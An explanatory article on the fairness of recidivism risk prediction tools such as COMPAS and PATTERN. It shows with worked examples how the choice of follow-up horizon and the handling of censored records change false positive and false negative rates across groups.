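# Fairness of recidivism risk prediction at fixed follow-up horizons

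## What reoffending risk tools predict and over what period

Recidivism is reoffending by someone the criminal justice system has already dealt with. A recidivism risk assessment tool is a formula that uses facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that American public agencies have used such tools for decades and that officials consult the scores when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Research on whether the tools are fair grew quickly after 2016, when the non-profit news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in one of them, COMPAS.

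Much of the argument since then has been about mistakes, such as whether a tool wrongly marks Black defendants as dangerous more often than white defendants, or misses more future arrests among women than among men. To count these mistakes, someone has to decide how long to track people after release or assessment, then see whether they are arrested again. This period is called the follow-up horizon, and a new arrest counts as recidivism only if it happens within it.

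### From a record to a decision

COMPAS is a commercial product of the company Northpointe. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that most defendants in the Florida county ProPublica studied answer the COMPAS questionnaire at jail booking. Official records supply the current charge and the criminal history. The software then multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results.

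Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the example of a hypothetical 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33. He has two arrests for misdemeanor assault and one each for domestic violence, a violent property offense and a weapons offense. His history of violence score is in the tenth decile, the highest, but his violent recidivism score is only in the third. His current age and his age at first arrest both lower the recidivism score, and current age carries a lot of weight. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, that score would be in the eighth decile.

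These tenths, or deciles, are ranks within a norm group, a reference sample of offenders that the agency selects. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The 51-year-old man is therefore low risk and his younger double high risk, but neither label is a probability. If the norm group consisted of very violent people, someone in a low decile could still have a considerable risk.

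Agencies use the scores differently. A probation office may use the risk scales to sort its caseload and give the full COMPAS assessment, which also covers topics such as housing, work and drug use, only to people who score medium or high. Officers can override the risk label. Northpointe expects an override rate of 8% to 15%, according to the company's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to agencies' questions.

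Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in bail decisions. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to score it only from administrative records, not from anything the defendant says in an interview. Staff assign points for nine factors, including age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates. The points convert to two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each locality writes a "release conditions matrix" that matches scores to conditions of release, but the judge may depart from it. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, a project that helps courts adopt the tool, describes these steps.

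In US federal prisons, a risk score can affect when a prisoner is released. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs or activities. These credits count toward earlier release to prerelease custody or supervised release (Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2026). Prisoners earn five more days per 30 if a tool called PATTERN rates them as minimum or low risk and their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. On the men's general scale, 39 points is low risk and 40 is medium, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). A man must also be rated minimum or low on a separate scale for violence. Over 360 days of steady participation, a single point can therefore reduce a man's credit by 60 days.

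Catalonia's prisons have used their own tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. Its full version uses 43 factors to classify people as low, medium or high risk. Prison staff use this risk level in the evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole.

### Which events count, and for how long

Evaluators cannot observe reoffending directly, so they rely on official records of new arrests, new convictions or returns to prison. The measured rate varies considerably depending on which of these they count. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, report older US figures showing that within three years of leaving jail or prison, two-thirds of people had a new arrest and half were reincarcerated for a new crime or a parole violation.

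In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) object to using rearrest as the measure of reoffending because a court has not scrutinized the arrest. They also object because police often arrest some demographic groups at higher rates than others, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce the disparity. Return to prison is also a flawed measure because courts are slow, and a person who finishes one sentence sometimes goes back to prison for a crime committed before that sentence. Singh and Castillo had to translate the legal rules into an algorithm to separate those cases from real recidivism. In 2023, the US Bureau of Prisons announced that it would try to build a reconviction measure for the federal system with the University of California, Berkeley. The National Institute of Justice thinks such a measure might remove some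 of the racial differences in PATTERN's predictions, but in 2024 it could not say when the data would be ready.

The four tools differ in the event they predict and in the time they allow for it.

| Tool | Decision it informs | What counts | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, general scale | Supervision and case planning | New misdemeanor or felony offense | Two years from assessment | *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* |
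| PATTERN, general scale | Time credits toward early release | Rearrest or return to federal custody | Three years from release | National Institute of Justice |
| PSA | Release before trial | Missed court date, new arrest, new violent arrest | Until the case ends | *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* |
| RisCanvi, general recidivism | Parole and sentence conditions | Return to prison on a new sentence | Five years from release | Singh and Castillo |

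The last two columns simplify how the tools work in practice. The two-year period for COMPAS applies to its general scale. For the violent scale, Northpointe modeled the time until a new offense against a person, with follow-up ranging from one to four years. PATTERN's developers built it on three-year outcomes, but the National Institute of Justice also checks it at one and two years. The PSA's window has no fixed length. The *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) covers risk "pending case disposition". Some jurisdictions take disposition to mean the verdict or dismissal and others the sentencing, so the period in which a defendant's new arrest counts can be longer in one county than in another.

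Even the event that RisCanvi predicts is open to dispute. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the data firm Dribia's audit of the tool for the Catalan government, counted new community sentences as well as prison terms as general recidivism. The auditors had follow-up data to 2020 on people who left prison in 2015. RisCanvi also scores the risk of violence inside prison, self-harm and breaking the terms of a sentence, and for these the auditors looked only six months past each assessment.

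### The errors among 1,000 people

In an invented example, an agency scores 1,000 people on release and follows them all for two years. It picks a cutoff score and "flags" everyone at or above it as higher risk.

| | Rearrested within two years | Not rearrested within two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 180 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 130 | 420 | 550 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

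The base rate is the share of the whole group rearrested by the horizon, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among people *not* rearrested: 180 of 600, or 30%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share not flagged among people who *were* rearrested: 130 of 400, or 32.5%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share rearrested among people flagged: 270 of 450, or 60%.

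The false positive rate, 30% here, is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who stayed clear of arrest, which is 40%. Both count the same 180 people, but the false positive rate divides them by everyone who stayed clear of arrest, while the 40% divides them by everyone flagged. All four quantities apply to one follow-up horizon only. Where the horizon matters, the notation is FPR(*t*), FNR(*t*) and PPV(*t*), where *t* is the time since release or assessment.

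The agency could apply the same formula to the same people but raise its cutoff so that it flags only 300 of them, of whom 210 are arrested again. The false positive rate would then fall to 90 of 600, or 15%, and the PPV would rise to 70%, but the false negative rate would rise to 190 of 400, or 47.5%.

Agencies trade false positives against false negatives when they set cutoffs, sometimes accepting a high rate of one to keep the other low. When Dribia's auditors counted only RisCanvi's "high" level as a flag, the full version flagged 6.4% of people who did not reoffend (the false positive rate) and missed 81.3% of those who did (the false negative rate) for general recidivism. The auditors concluded that no set of cutoffs would do well on every measure, and they advised against choosing cutoffs on technical grounds alone. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose team designed the original formula, told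 Euronews (2024) that the people in charge can adjust the balance between false negatives and false positives. Northpointe also lets agencies move the COMPAS cutoffs, and suggests that a rural community might treat people as high risk for violence from decile 7, while a city would keep to 8 or consider 9.

Two fairness criteria recur in this literature. A tool has **calibration** at *t* if people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest by *t*, whatever their group. If half of the men who score 7 are rearrested within two years, so should half of the women who score 7. A tool satisfies **equalized odds** at *t* if FPR(*t*) and FNR(*t*) are each equal across groups. If the table above describes men, the tool meets equalized odds when it also flags 30% of the women who are not rearrested and misses 32.5% of the women who are, whatever share of women are rearrested. Exact equality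 is rare in real data, so Singh and Castillo measure how far a tool is from equalized odds. They find the widest gap between any two groups in false positive rates and in false negative rates, and take the larger of the two.

An evaluator checks calibration by grouping people by score and then looking at their outcomes, but checks equalized odds by grouping people by outcome and then looking at who was flagged. The evaluator must choose a follow-up horizon before grouping people by outcome.

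### Who pays for each error

A person wrongly flagged as high risk may lose the extra five days of credit a month in federal prison, or face stricter conditions of release before trial. Nguyen and colleagues write that longer sentences also strain families emotionally and economically, and feed cycles of crime and poverty in neighborhoods with high incarceration rates. The harm can be smaller when a probation office uses COMPAS to decide who gets a fuller assessment, because a wrong flag may then mean more appointments and perhaps some treatment that the person could use.

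A false negative harms the public and, if the new offense has a victim, that victim. How serious the harm is depends on which offenses the outcome includes. PATTERN's general scale counts an arrest for drunk driving the same as an arrest for robbery. Arrest records also include some people who committed no crime and omit others whose crimes were never discovered.

Whether a person counts as a recidivist depends on how long the evaluator follows them. If a tool flags a man at release and police arrest him in month 20, an evaluator who checks at one year records a false positive, while one who checks at two years records a true positive from the same score and cutoff. If his score had been below the cutoff, the prediction would have counted as correct at one year and as a false negative at two. Among men who left federal prisons in fiscal year 2019, the National Institute of Justice counted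 28.5% as recidivists at one year and 39.8% at two, so the classification of about one man in nine changed between the two checks. A court that wants to know whether a tool's errors fall equally on two groups therefore has to choose which follow-up period's error rates to compare.

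## How the follow-up period changes error rates: the mathematics

Two evaluators can study the same tool, people and cutoff but reach opposite conclusions about which group has the higher false positive rate because they stop counting arrests at different dates. This can happen even if neither makes a mistake, and some notation makes it easier to see why.

Let *T* be the time from release to a person's next arrest, with *T* infinite for someone police never arrest again. Let *S* be the person's score, *c* the cutoff and *g* the group. The rates for group *g* at horizon *t* are:

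- FPR_g(t) = P(S ≥ c | T > t, g)
- FNR_g(t) = P(S < c | T ≤ t, g)
- PPV_g(t) = P(T ≤ t | S ≥ c, g)

The rates are the same as before, but written for one group at a time. The base rate for group g is p_g(t) = P(T ≤ t | g), where P stands for a share or probability and the vertical bar means "among".

*Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* (Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona, 2017) describes equivalent definitions for medical tests, with a blood marker in place of the score and disease onset in place of the arrest. ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants also fits this form. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) writes the comparison's two error rates in terms of time to recidivism, with a two-year horizon.

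Real records often end before the horizon, which makes these rates harder to estimate. But the effects described below would appear even if every arrest date were known exactly.

### How each rate moves

The base rate and the PPV can only go up as the horizon lengthens. The base rate rises because anyone who has been rearrested stays counted at every later horizon. The PPV rises because the tool flags people at release, so the flagged group stays the same while more of its members are rearrested.

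Both error rates can rise or fall as the follow-up period lengthens. Each new arrest moves one person from the "not rearrested" group to the "rearrested" group without changing their score. The FPR is the flagged share of the first group. It falls if police arrest a larger share of the flagged people in that group than of the unflagged people, and rises if they arrest a smaller share. A tool that still separates higher from lower risk in the third year will therefore have a falling FPR that year. Once its scores stop predicting rearrest, the FPR levels off. This could realistically happen, since Kamarudin and colleagues note that a marker measured only at the start can lose predictive power as the target date gets further away.

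The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rearrested people who were not flagged. A longer follow-up period raises the FNR when this share is higher among the newly rearrested than among those rearrested earlier. This happens when most of the flagged people who will be rearrested are rearrested early.

At release, nobody has a new arrest, so a group's FPR is the share of its members that the tool flags. The FPR gap between two groups therefore starts as the gap in their flag rates. After that, each group's FPR depends on when its flagged and unflagged members are arrested.

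### A gap that reverses

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and flags 400 in each group. An evaluator checks their records after one year and again after three.

| | A, one year | B, one year | A, three years | B, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 200 | 120 | 220 | 260 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 60 | 30 | 100 | 90 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 200 | 280 | 180 | 140 |
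| Not flagged, not rearrested | 540 | 570 | 500 | 510 |
| Base rate | 26.0% | 15.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |
| FPR | 27.0% | 32.9% | 26.5% | 21.5% |
| FNR | 23.1% | 20.0% | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| PPV | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

At one year, the FPR is 200 of 740 in group A and 280 of 850 in group B, so the tool wrongly flags members of B more often. At three years, it is 180 of 680 in A and 140 of 650 in B, so the tool wrongly flags members of A more often. The scores and the cutoff have not changed, but the FPR has gone from 5.9 percentage points higher in B to 4.9 points higher in A.

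More false positives became true positives in group B than in group A. Between the two checks, police arrested 140 of the 280 flagged members of B who had not been arrested by one year, but only 20 of the 200 in A. The FNR gap widened from 3.1 points to 5.5 but did not reverse, with group A having the higher rate at both checks. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a longer horizon will change both error gaps in the same way.

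The reversal also carries over to punishment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a policy under which flagged people receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' FPRs. If a flag adds 12 months in prison, members of B who have not reoffended by one year have served about three weeks more on average than such members of A. Among people who have not reoffended by three years, members of A have served about 18 days more on average. The difference reverses because the two averages cover different people, not because anyone's sentence changed.

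In this invented example, group A had the higher base rate at one year, but group B had the higher rate at three years. A similar crossing occurs in parole records from Georgia, discussed later.

### Why equal PPV and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova links the four quantities in one equation. Its derivation takes three steps and starts with a group of *N* people at a single horizon, with base rate *p*.

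1. The number of people rearrested is *Np*. The tool flagged a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *Np*(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, or *Np*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV in all.
3. The FPR is this number divided by the *N*(1 − *p*) people not rearrested.

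*N* cancels, which leaves:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A at one year, the right-hand side is 0.351 × 1 × 0.769, which gives the 27.0% in the table.

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds of rearrest. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their odds. All three rates can therefore match only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no false positives.

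An earlier draft of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives the figures for COMPAS at two years. Black defendants had a base rate of 51%, an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 28%. White defendants had a base rate of 39%, an FPR of 23% and an FNR of 48%. The base rates correspond to odds of 1.04 and 0.64, so even with identical PPVs and FNRs, the FPR for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, mainly because the FNR was also lower for Black defendants.

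An agency can choose which equality to give up. It can keep the PPVs equal and equalize the FPRs, but the FNRs will then differ. Chouldechova calculates that for COMPAS this would raise the FNR for Black defendants to around 70%, a large loss of accuracy. The agency can instead keep the PPVs and FNRs equal and let the FPRs differ. Or it can equalize both error rates and accept unequal PPVs, for example by giving each group its own cutoff. Chouldechova thinks this last option may be best in at least some cases.

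The equation holds separately at every horizon, with p(t), PPV(t), FNR(t) and FPR(t). The conflict therefore arises at any horizon where the base rates differ, and its size depends on the horizon. At one year, the odds of rearrest in group A are twice those in group B (0.351 against 0.176), so equal PPVs and FNRs would require an FPR twice as high for A. At three years, the odds are 0.471 for A and 0.538 for B, so the same condition would require an FPR about one-eighth lower for A. The base rates cross somewhere between one and three years, and at that horizon the equation allows the two groups to have equal PPVs, FNRs and FPRs.

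The horizon matters even if the groups' base rates never cross. If the ratio of base rates stays constant, longer follow-up makes the conflict worse, because the odds ratio grows as the rates rise. For example, when one group's base rate is 1.5 times the other's, the odds ratio is 1.6 at rates of 15% and 10%, and 2.25 at rates of 60% and 40%.

### The impossibility theorem and its exceptions

Chouldechova's equation applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

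- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% are in fact rearrested, and so on for every score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal FPRs and equal FNRs. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal.

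For the proof, let *x* be the average score of people in a group who are not rearrested and *y* the average score of those who are. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)](1 − *y*). The balance conditions require both groups to have the same *x* and the same *y*. If their base rates differ, this is possible only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If their base rates are equal, the two groups' equations are identical and the conditions do not conflict.

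The odds of rearrest appear here again, and they depend on *t*. In their criminal justice example, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the positive class as defendants arrested again "within some fixed time window". If rearrested people in both invented groups have an average score of 60%, calibrated scores at one year would have to average 14% among people in group A who are not rearrested, but only 7% among those in group B. At three years, the averages would have to be 19% in group A and 22% in group B.

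A score can be calibrated in this strict sense at only one horizon. If 30% of the people with a given score are rearrested within one year and a larger share within three, the score cannot equal both rates. A time-to-event model gives each person a separate probability for each horizon, but the theorem then applies to the probabilities at every horizon.

The weaker kind of calibration, which only compares the groups with each other, does not carry over from one horizon to another either. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups score 7, and police arrest 50 from each group within two years, so the score is calibrated at two years. If 40 of the arrests in one group and only 25 in the other came in the first year, the score is not calibrated at one year.

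Calibration does not guarantee equal PPVs either, as Chouldechova notes. For example, a tool might flag everyone who scores 6 or 9, where a 6 means a 40% chance of rearrest and a 9 means an 80% chance in both groups. If half the flagged members of one group score 6 and half score 9, that group's PPV is 60%. If three-quarters of the flagged members of the other group score 6, its PPV is 50%.

The loose link between scores and flags leaves some room for compromise. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the flag. They show that both requirements can then be met under certain conditions, even with the same cutoff for everyone.

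For example, suppose a flag has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% in two groups with base rates of 30% and 50%. In the first group, 60% of flagged people and about 14% of unflagged people are rearrested, compared with about 78% and 27% in the second. If each person's score is the rearrest rate for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated by construction. Any cutoff between 27% and 60% then flags the same people as before, so the error rates stay equal across groups.

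The drawbacks are that the PPVs differ and that the score has to take account of group membership. In this crude form, the score also ignores finer differences in risk between people, although Reich and Vijaykumar provide an algorithm that searches for the most accurate score meeting both criteria. Their conditions for success depend on the groups' base rates, the cutoff and the quality of the data. A solution for two-year outcomes may therefore fail for three-year outcomes, which have different base rates.

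### Equalized odds at one horizon and at all of them

A tool can satisfy equalized odds exactly at one horizon and miss by a wide margin at the next. For example, groups C and D might again have 1,000 people and 400 flags each. If police arrest 150 flagged and 50 unflagged people in each group by the end of year one, both groups have an FPR of 31.3% and an FNR of 25%, so the tool meets equalized odds at that horizon.

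Over the next two years, police arrest another 50 flagged and 50 unflagged people in C, but 150 flagged and 50 unflagged people in D. At three years, the FPR is 28.6% in C and 16.7% in D, and the FNR is 33.3% in C and 25% in D. The evaluator could not have predicted these differences from the one-year tables, which were identical.

A result about flag rates helps to show how often to expect this. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a tool can flag the same share of two groups and also meet equalized odds only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags people at random. A group's flag rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, so if both groups have the same FNR and FPR, their flag rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). This factor is zero only when the tool flags people who will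 be rearrested at the same rate as people who will not.

Flag rates are fixed on the day of release, but base rates change as the follow-up period lengthens. Groups A and B both have a flag rate of 40%, so this tool can meet equalized odds only at a horizon where their base rates are equal. When flag rates differ, equalized odds can hold with unequal base rates, but only if the gap between the base rates is a specific size.

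Requiring equalized odds at *every* horizon is much stricter. Very soon after release, the FPR almost equals the flag rate, so equal FPRs at the shortest horizons require equal flag rates. The result of Bargh and colleagues then applies at every later horizon. Unless the flag is useless, the groups must have equal base rates at all of them, which means that their members must be rearrested at the same pace throughout. If the groups are rearrested at different paces, no adjustment to the score or cutoff can satisfy the requirement. An evaluator who checks only at one, two and three years applies a weaker requirement, and could in principle find equalized odds at all three dates despite different base rates.

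### Equal treatment of people with the same arrest date

These gaps in error rates can arise even when the tool treats people with exactly the same outcome alike. To pass this stricter test, the tool must flag the same share of each group among people arrested in month 20, for example, and likewise for every other month and for people never arrested. In the notation above, *S* is independent of *g* given *T*.

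| Time of next arrest | Share flagged, both groups | People in group E | People in group F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 70% | 200 | 200 |
| Years two and three | 50% | 100 | 300 |
| Later or never | 20% | 700 | 500 |

At one year, both groups have a base rate of 20% and an FNR of 30%. Some of the 800 people in each group without a new arrest will be arrested in year two or three, and there are three times as many of them in group F as in group E. The tool flags half of these people, and they count as false positives at one year, so the FPR is 31.3% in F and 23.8% in E. At three years, the FPR is 20% in both groups, but the FNR is 36.7% in E and 42.0% in F.

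In general, let h(s) be the share flagged among people whose next arrest comes at time *s*. Then FPR_g(t) is the average of h(T) over the members of group *g* with *T* > *t*. The function *h* is the same for both groups, but each group averages it over its own later arrest times. The groups' FPRs can therefore differ even when their base rates at *t* are equal, because the base rate counts only arrests up to *t* and the FPR depends on arrest times after *t*. The exception for equal base rates in the impossibility theorem thus makes fairness possible but does not guarantee it.

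Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, and that tests most often misclassify people close to the threshold. A test's apparent accuracy therefore depends on how many people are near the threshold. In their simulations, 20% of people had the disease in each of two populations, but a test caught 85% of cases in one and 98% in the other, where fewer people were near the threshold.

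For recidivism, the continuous scale is time to arrest and the threshold is the horizon. With a one-year horizon, a man who is flagged as high risk and arrested in month 13 counts as a false positive, although he may closely resemble a man arrested in month 11. A group with many arrests just after the horizon will have more of these false positives.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that an FPR gap on its own is weak evidence of discrimination, because error rates mainly reflect how risk is distributed within each group. Even if an agency estimates everyone's risk correctly and holds everyone to the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate will typically have the higher FPR.

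The paper adds two examples in which the FPR is misleading. If prosecutors began to charge many low-risk Black people with minor drug crimes, the FPR for Black defendants would fall because more of them would be correctly left unflagged, yet the policy would hurt the people the metric is supposed to protect. In data from Broward County, deliberately making Black defendants' scores less accurate also equalized the FPRs, but only when those scores were barely better than chance.

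The reversal between groups A and B supports part of this criticism. The gap changes sign while the tool stays the same, so it depends on the tool, the two groups and the horizon together. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that statistical measures of fairness alone are not enough to distinguish the causal mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data.

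This is not a reason to ignore error rates. A person who is wrongly flagged loses the same months of freedom whether the cause is a bad formula or the timing of other people's arrests. The FPR measures how often this happens in each group, so it is better used to see whom the mistakes harm than to prove what caused them.

### Cumulative and interval horizons

Every horizon so far has been cumulative, meaning that it starts at release and includes everyone. An evaluator can instead use an interval horizon, which covers a later period, such as years two and three, and leaves out anyone already rearrested in year one. Medical researchers do something similar when they start measuring from a later "landmark" date, as *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* describes.

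For an interval from *a* to *b*, the FNR becomes P(S < c | a < T ≤ b, g) and the PPV becomes P(T ≤ b | S ≥ c, T > a, g). The FPR is the same as the cumulative FPR at *b*, because everyone who reaches *b* without a new arrest also reached *a* without one. This holds as long as the agency does not rescore anyone in the meantime.

For groups A and B, the two ways of counting give these results:

| | A, within three years | B, within three years | A, during years two and three | B, during years two and three |
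|---|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 740 | 850 |
| Base rate | 32.0% | 35.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |
| FPR | 26.5% | 21.5% | 26.5% | 21.5% |
| FNR | 31.3% | 25.7% | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| PPV | 55.0% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Over the full three years, the tool appears only slightly worse at predicting arrests in group A than in group B. In the later interval, however, it misses two-thirds of arrests in group A, compared with 30% in group B. The gap in the cumulative FNR is small because most of group A's arrests came in the first year, when the tool did well, and the three-year rate still includes them.

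An interval horizon suits decisions about people who have already stayed out of trouble for a while, such as whether to end supervision after a year. It is less suited to decisions on the day of release, when nobody knows who will stay out of trouble for that year. It also changes the comparison between groups, because the people left after the first year are a selected set, and the selection may have removed a larger share of one group than of the other. In the example, 26% of group A has dropped out by then, compared with 15% of group B.

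Another option, from medical statistics, is to keep the comparison group fixed. Kamarudin and colleagues describe studies that compare people who fall ill at a particular time with those who stay healthy through a long, preset period, such as two years in breast cancer screening. For recidivism, the FPR would always be calculated from people with no new arrest in, say, three years. It would no longer vary with the date of the arrests under study, but it would still depend on the choice of three years.

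### Averaging over time

Combining the results from different horizons into one number can hide differences between groups. For groups A and B, the FPR gap (B minus A) is 5.9 points at one year and −4.9 points at three. The average is 0.5 points, which suggests near-equality even though the gap was much larger at both horizons. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 5.4 points, which shows that a disparity exists but not which group has the higher FPR at each horizon.

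Published summary measures are more sophisticated but lose information in similar ways. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, judge time-to-event models by the largest gap at any time between a group's average predicted chance of remaining event-free and the overall average. This measure uses only the model's predictions, so two models with the same value could make quite different errors about who is rearrested.

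A more common summary is the concordance index, which measures how often, in pairs of people, the model gave the higher risk to the one who had the event first. Kamarudin and colleagues describe a version that is a weighted average of accuracy at each time, with most weight on periods when events are frequent and many people are still at risk. Poor performance in a third year with few events would barely affect it.

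The index can also hide differences between groups. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prove that it is a weighted average of separate values for every pairing of groups. Suppose a model correctly ranks 80% of mixed pairs in which the member of group A is arrested first, but only 60% of those in which the member of group B is. With equal weights, the average is 70%, which hides the disadvantage to B. Wang and colleagues propose reporting each value separately. They study medical risk, and they prefer rankings to fixed-horizon error rates because those rates depend on the horizon chosen and because scarce treatment should go to whoever ranks highest. Each of their separate values still pools early and late events.

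There is a reasonable case for using summary measures instead of checking fairness at one fixed date. Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, argue that a fixed date works only if it is also when decisions are made, which they say is generally not so. They also tested whether existing summary measures can detect unfairness. In 29 datasets, they scrambled the information on a growing share of the disadvantaged group, from none to 90%, and trained a model on each version. The difference in concordance between the groups grew steadily as that share increased.

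That is good evidence that a summary can detect a defect in the data unrelated to timing. The experiment did not include a disparity that appears late or changes direction, and Sonabend and colleagues recommend that future work test biases that begin only after a certain time.

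## Measuring error rates when follow-up is incomplete

The examples so far assumed that every arrest date is known. In real records, some people have been out for only 14 months when the data end, some move to another state, and some return to custody for breaking a supervision rule. If such a person had no new arrest before follow-up ended, an evaluator using a two-year horizon does not know whether to count them as rearrested. FPR(*t*) is a share of the people not rearrested by *t*, so the evaluator cannot count its numerator or its denominator.

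Statisticians call this early end of observation "censoring". Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, point out that most work on fairness assumes a known outcome for everyone, an assumption they consider impractical for recidivism prediction.

### Ten people, three answers

Suppose an agency flags five of ten people at release, and an evaluator wants the false positive rate at 24 months. The records of two flagged people end in month 9.

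| Person | Flagged | Record | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Rearrested in month 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | Ends in month 9, no arrest | 0 each |
| 4 | Yes | Rearrested in month 15 | 2 |
| 5 | Yes | No arrest in 24 months | 2 |
| 6 | No | Rearrested in month 6 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | No | No arrest in 24 months | 1 each |

The evaluator can drop persons 2 and 3, count them as not rearrested, or use the weights in the last column to let similar people represent them.

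| Treatment of persons 2 and 3 | Flagged, not rearrested | All not rearrested | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1 | 5 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Count them as not rearrested | 3 | 7 | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Weight the others | 2 | 6 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The weights come from inverse probability of censoring weighting. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* describes the usual method, which starts by estimating the chance that a person's record has not yet ended at each point in time. Four flagged people were still free of arrest in month 9, and two of their records ended then, so a flagged person had a one-half chance of remaining under observation after that month. Persons 4 and 5 remained, so each gets a weight of 1 ÷ ½ = 2. Person 1 was arrested before any record ended and keeps a weight of 1. People whose records end early get a weight of 0.

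The method in effect assumes that persons 2 and 3 would have had the same outcomes as persons 4 and 5, one of whom was arrested. If so, the true FPR is 2 of 6, or 33.3%. Dropping persons 2 and 3 gives 20%, the same FPR as assuming that police arrested both. Counting them as not rearrested assumes that police arrested neither, and gives 42.9%. The true FPR must be one of these three figures, but choosing among them requires an assumption about the missing months.

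The weights must depend on the flag. If the evaluator had pooled all ten people, everyone who completed 24 months would have had a weight of 4/3, because two of the eight people still free of arrest in month 9 left follow-up. A common weight cancels out of the FPR, so the FPR would have stayed at 20%, the same as if the evaluator had dropped persons 2 and 3. The FNR would still have changed, to 30%, because people rearrested early and late would have had different weights.

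### Kaplan-Meier and time-dependent ROC curves

A Kaplan-Meier curve gives the same answer through a different calculation. It estimates the share of a group not yet rearrested at each point in time. At each arrest date, the evaluator multiplies the current share by the fraction of people still under observation who were not rearrested that day. Someone whose record ends in month 9 is included in the calculation only until then.

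For the five flagged people, the curve falls to 80% in month 3. In month 15, police arrest one of the two people still under observation, so the curve halves to 40%. For the five unflagged people, the curve falls to 80% in month 6 and stays there. Forty percent of the five flagged people is two, and 80% of the five unflagged people is four, so the FPR is again 2 of 6.

These calculations apply to a single cutoff. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every possible cutoff by plotting the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR, against the FPR. *Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker* (Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe, 2000) proposed a separate curve for each horizon. The area under the curve at *t* is the chance that a randomly chosen person rearrested by *t* has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Two groups can have identical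 curves and still have different error rates, because the same cutoff can correspond to a different point on each group's curve.

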